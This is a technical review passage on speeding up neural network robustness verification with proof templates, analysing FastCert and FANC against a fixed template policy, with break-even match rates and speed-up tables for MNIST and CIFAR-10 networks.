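Das and colleagues verified three families of queries with DeepZ. The first had 1,000 queries in which one to 30 randomly chosen pixels could take any value. The others were the 2×2 patches and, on MNIST only, the small changes in rotation, contrast and brightness that Fischer and colleagues had used. The main results cover the random-pixel queries on 100 images per network, and results for the other two families followed similar trends.

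Match rates rose with depth in nearly all networks. At the first layer, joint stability usually dropped quickly as p rose, and the template matched very few queries. At later layers, joint stability dropped less and the template matched more queries, except in the standard and PGD networks on CIFAR-10, where match rates stayed low at every layer. On MNIST, the standard and PGD networks had lower match rates than the other networks mainly in the early layers.

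Networks trained with certified bounds did better, but not uniformly. At layer 2 on MNIST, the template matched about 80% of queries on the TAPS network and under 60% on the CPD network. The TAPS and SABR networks for MNIST also had some matches at layer 1, where their CIFAR-10 counterparts had none. Fischer and colleagues matched 85.6% of patch queries at layer 2 on a network of the same size, which they had also trained with bounds, for patches. A patch changes four neighbouring pixels, whereas the queries here change up to 30 pixels anywhere in the image.

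The CURE network for MNIST had low joint stability J_p at the strictest thresholds (p near 1), yet its template matched about 60% to 80% of queries from layer 2 onwards. A template doesn't have to cover every query, so at a match rate of 70% the relevant value is J_0.7, which was still high.

Das and colleagues conclude that joint stability effectively explains the match rates. They plot it next to the match rates, and in most networks the two rise together. However, they give no cut-off for how much joint stability is enough, and FastCert, the tool they built after the study, samples queries and counts matches directly instead of using the measure. Computing J_p could still be useful as a first filter, because it requires only the abstract states of some sample queries and no templates.

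### The break-even match rate

The match rate needed to save time depends on the layer k at which templates are checked. By the running-time formula, templates break even at a match rate ρ_min equal to the time per query spent building and checking them, as a fraction of a full pass, multiplied by L/(L − k).

Suppose one template adds 5% of a pass per query, which is about what Fischer and colleagues' patch timings imply, and that the overhead grows in proportion to the number of templates. For a seven-layer network, the break-even match rates are:

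| Template layer | One template | Two templates | Four templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8% | 11.7% | 23.3% |
| 2 | 7.0% | 14.0% | 28.0% |
| 3 | 8.8% | 17.5% | 35.0% |
| 4 | 11.7% | 23.3% | 46.7% |
| 5 | 17.5% | 35.0% | 70.0% |
| 6 | 35.0% | 70.0% | 140.0% |

One template at layer 2 breaks even when 7% of queries match it, and one at layer 6 breaks even at 35%. Four templates at layer 6 can never save time, because a match there skips only a seventh of the verification pass, while the templates add a fifth of a pass to every query.

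These thresholds are low compared with the match rates in the 2022 experiments, so templates that match a good share of queries nearly always save some time. Templates lose time mostly when they match almost no queries, as happens on many networks.

### FastCert

FastCert makes the choice separately for each image, before verification starts. It considers every layer where ρ_min is at most 100% for at least one number of templates, and tries one, two and four templates at each.

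1. For a layer k and a number m, FastCert builds m templates from balls with different pixel masks.
2. It draws 200 few-pixel queries on the image, propagates each to layer k and counts how many lie inside a template.
3. If the estimated match rate is at least ρ_min, the setting is viable. For each layer, FastCert keeps the viable setting with the highest match rate.
4. If no layer has a viable setting, FastCert verifies the image without templates.

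For one MNIST image on a CPD network, FastCert chose two templates at each of layers 2 and 3 and one at each of layers 4 and 5.

Das and colleagues estimated the match rate ten times at each of several sample sizes from 10 to 600 queries, and the estimates stopped varying much at around 200. With 200 queries, an estimate of 7% has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. An error of that size rarely changes the decision whether to use templates, because most match rates are far from the threshold. The exception they mention is a CPD network for MNIST with two templates at layer 1, where the match rate is so close to the threshold that even 600 queries don't settle the decision. A wrong decision in such a case does little harm, since templates near break-even neither save nor lose much time.

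The sample may also differ from the real workload. In the sample-size tests, each query let 5 to 20 pixels vary, but the few-pixel verifiers can produce queries that let 100 or more vary. If FastCert samples in the same way during verification, it will overestimate the match rate for the larger queries.

FastCert's viability test treats every layer as if it were the only one with templates. Suppose 85% of queries match at layer 2 and 87% would match at layer 5. Layer 5 passes its threshold of 17.5%, but only the 15% of queries that don't match at layer 2 reach it. If every query that matches at layer 2 would also match at layer 5, about 13% of those that reach layer 5 match there, which is below the threshold. The mistake adds only about 0.2% to the running time, because so few queries reach the unnecessary check.

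Profiling also takes time. Trying one, two and four templates at six layers means building 42 templates. If each takes as long as 20 passes, as Fischer and colleagues' timings for patches suggest, building them takes 840 passes, and the samples add at most 200. For an image with 75,000 queries, this is 1.4% of the work. For the 729 patch positions on an MNIST image, profiling would take longer than the verification itself. FastCert as published therefore suits large families of queries. A user with a few hundred queries per image would do better to choose the layers once and use them for all images.

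### The fixed policy and its origin

Das and colleagues compare FastCert with a fixed policy that puts one template at layer 2 and one at layer 3 of every network. They attribute this policy to Fischer and colleagues, who found it worked best for patches on MNIST, and to *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks* (Ugare, Singh and Misailovic, 2022), which introduced the tool FANC.

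FANC uses templates from one network to verify approximate copies of it, such as copies with weights rounded to fewer bits or with the smallest weights removed. It widens each template around the value that the new network computes for the unchanged image, then proves the widened template again on the new network, so a template that no longer works cannot produce a false proof. The method works only if the copies behave much like the original.

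FANC tuned its templates for each network rather than following the fixed policy. Ugare and colleagues placed templates at a single layer and divided the image into square masks with one template each. They chose the layer, which was 2 or 3, and the mask size by trying the options on a few images. Judging by the mask sizes, the number of templates ranged from one to 16. The fixed policy is therefore a weaker baseline than a policy tuned for each network, and FastCert's advantage over a tuned policy is unknown.

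FANC's timings also show that the time spent building templates can cancel most of the time they save. The table gives the average time per image for 2×2 patches on the four original networks, before any approximation. The last column is calculated from the published times.

| Network | Templates | Plain (s) | With templates (s) | Building (s) | Speed-up without building | Speed-up with building |
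|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 16 | 31.71 | 11.31 | 11.21 | 2.80× | 1.41× |
| MNIST, convolutional | 4 | 34.97 | 23.36 | 6.93 | 1.50× | 1.15× |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 4 | 80.98 | 43.27 | 26.48 | 1.87× | 1.16× |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 1 | 147.96 | 105.05 | 31.62 | 1.41× | 1.08× |

FANC spreads the building time over many copies of the network, so the first speed-up is the fairer measure for it. The second applies to a single network. Building a template took about as long as 16 ordinary passes on the fully connected MNIST network and about 205 on the convolutional CIFAR-10 network, so λ can differ by more than a factor of ten between networks.

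### 750,000 queries per network

For the main evaluation, Das and colleagues used queries for three changed pixels from Calzone and CoVerD, the covering-based verifiers for few-pixel attacks. They ran 75,000 queries per image on ten images per network, so the time spent building templates hardly matters. For each of the two datasets, they tested a medium, a large and a convolutional CPD network, and one each with CURE, PGD and standard training. They left out networks trained with SABR and TAPS because far fewer of the queries could be verified on them. With two query generators and two template shapes, boxes and zonotopes, this gives 48 runs.

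The table shows the 12 runs with Calzone's queries and DeepZ. A speed-up below 1 means that verification took longer than without templates.

| Dataset | Network | Verified | Matched, fixed policy | Matched, FastCert | Speed-up, fixed policy | Speed-up, FastCert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | CPD, medium | 92.4% | 57.8% | 85.2% | 1.28× | 1.41× |
| MNIST | CPD, large | 88.4% | 87.0% | 98.6% | 1.91× | 2.10× |
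| MNIST | CPD, convolutional | 84.5% | 68.4% | 72.0% | 1.08× | 1.06× |
| MNIST | CURE | 44.5% | 43.7% | 85.3% | 1.12× | 1.24× |
| MNIST | PGD | 92.6% | 0.5% | 88.7% | 0.91× | 1.17× |
| MNIST | Standard | 96.5% | 56.0% | 90.2% | 1.21× | 1.34× |
| CIFAR-10 | CPD, medium | 97.6% | 43.1% | 60.9% | 1.20× | 1.25× |
| CIFAR-10 | CPD, large | 95.2% | 46.3% | 68.4% | 1.31× | 1.45× |
| CIFAR-10 | CPD, convolutional | 85.3% | 58.5% | 84.5% | 1.01× | 1.08× |
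| CIFAR-10 | CURE | 94.8% | 3.5% | 31.5% | 0.94× | 1.02× |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 58.1% | 0.0% | 10.2% | 0.92× | 1.05× |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 54.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.90× | 0.99× |

The match rates appear to be shares of the verified queries. A query that matches a template is verified, and DeepZ verified 44.5% of the queries on the CURE network for MNIST, so the 85.3% match rate there cannot be a share of all queries. Over all queries, the match rate would be about 38%, which also fits the modest speed-up.

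Over all 48 runs, the fixed policy ran at between 0.86 and 1.91 times the speed of plain verification. FastCert ranged from 0.96 to 2.10 times. It was faster than the fixed policy in 46 runs, tied in one and slightly slower in one. Its average speed-up over the fixed policy was 1.13×, or 1.10× with DeepZ and 1.17× with boxes. (An online abstract by Das and colleagues gives 1.3×, which these two averages rule out, so a digit has probably gone missing.)

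FastCert gained most over the fixed policy where layers 2 and 3 are the wrong place to match templates. On the PGD network for MNIST, the fixed policy matched 0.5% of queries and FastCert matched 88.7%. The speed-up was still only 1.17×, presumably because most of these matches came in late layers, where little work remains to skip.

The shape also affects whether templates save time. On the standard MNIST network, DeepZ templates matched up to 90.2% of queries and gave a speed-up of 1.34×. Box templates matched none under either policy, although boxes could verify 89.7% of the same queries. Box templates probably failed because boxes lose so much precision on this network that they can prove only a ball around the image that is too small to make a useful template. Boxes can still prove the queries because each query changes far fewer pixels than the ball does.

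#### Avoiding the slowdowns

The fixed policy was slower than plain verification in 19 runs, by 10.1% on average. In those runs, FastCert was on average about 2% faster than plain verification. FastCert was slower than plain verification in only seven runs, by an average of 1.6%, which is close to the 1.4% estimated above. These slowdowns come from profiling, which FastCert has to do before it can detect that templates don't help.

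The slowdown of the fixed policy is surprisingly large for two comparisons of boxes. On the PGD network for MNIST with boxes, the checks added between 0.8 and 0.9 milliseconds per query, whereas Fischer and colleagues needed about 0.07 milliseconds for one check on a desktop processor. The plain verifier was also slow. It took between 4 and 12 milliseconds per query on an Nvidia A100 graphics processor, which can do the arithmetic for a box pass through a small fully connected network in well under a millisecond. Most of the time was probably fixed overhead for each call, because the program seems to have processed queries one at a time. If so, the speed-ups, like those in the 2022 experiments, may not carry over to a batched verifier.

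#### Where the time went

The running times of all 48 runs add up to about 70 hours without templates, 66 hours with the fixed policy and 59 hours with FastCert. Das and colleagues report the seven-hour difference between the last two. Compared with using no templates, FastCert saved 11 hours, an overall speed-up of about 1.19×.

About four fifths of the 11 hours saved came from the medium and large CPD networks, which account for 16 of the 48 runs. On the other 32 runs, FastCert's overall speed-up was about 1.05×, and the fixed policy lost nearly two hours. CPD training resembles the training in the 2022 experiments, so most of the savings still come from the kind of network on which templates were first tested.

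Das and colleagues also report a significance test over the 48 pairs of runs, with p = 3.1 × 10⁻⁹. The same 12 networks appear four times each, so the pairs are not independent and the true uncertainty is larger than the p-value suggests. The direction of the result is hardly in doubt, though, because 46 of the 48 pairs were wins.

### Many matches, little saved

On the convolutional CPD network for MNIST, FastCert matched 72.0% of the verified queries but ran only 1.06 times as fast as plain DeepZ. About 61% of all queries matched, and together these matches saved less than 6% of the running time, so each saved about a tenth of a pass after overheads. With boxes and CoVerD's queries on CIFAR-10, the match rate was higher, at 91.7%, but the speed-up was only 1.01×.

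The templates sit in the linear layers at the end of this network, after the convolutional layers, where most of the computation happens. The cost formula assumes that every layer takes the same time, so it overestimates the time saved by a match at a late linear layer. Das and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a cost model that accounts for the type of layer. With measured layer times, FastCert could have detected that templates are barely worthwhile on this network. This is also the only run where FastCert did worse than the fixed policy, which matched fewer queries but reached a speedup of 1.08×.

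FANC did better on its convolutional CIFAR-10 network, which has four convolutional and four linear layers. With one template at layer 3, it matched 59% of the patch queries on a copy of the network with slightly rounded weights and ran 1.41 times as fast as DeepZ, not counting the time to build the template. Each match saved about half a pass, which suggests that the template sat among the convolutional layers. So queries can match early in a convolutional network, but with one network and 961 patches per image, building the template used up most of the time saved.

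### What the speed-ups leave out

The evaluation covers only incomplete verification. Calzone and CoVerD call a complete solver for pixel sets that they cannot prove with incomplete verification, and Das and colleagues switched this step off to isolate the effect of templates. Templates don't make the solver faster, so the speed-up for a full verification run is smaller. If the solver took half the total time, for example, a speed-up of 1.19× on the other half would give 1.09× overall.

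The runs also used DeepZ and box bounds in place of GPUPoly, the version of DeepPoly that Calzone uses for its boxes, because DeepPoly was too slow for an evaluation of this size. Box bounds may fail on some pixel sets that DeepPoly can prove, and each of those sets must then be covered with smaller ones. The speed-ups therefore measure the effect of templates on a DeepZ or box verifier for these queries. Their effect on the original Calzone or CoVerD has not been tested. Because DeepPoly takes longer per query, each template match could save more time, but a miss would also require more work unless the verifier stores the linear bounds of the earlier layers.

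Every template in the study serves a single image. *Proof Transfer for Neural Network Verification* had already considered templates built offline from a dataset for use on unseen images. Das and colleagues suggest reusing templates across several images as future work. This would spread the time spent building a template over many more queries, but the layer-k states of two different images differ far more than those of two patches on the same image.
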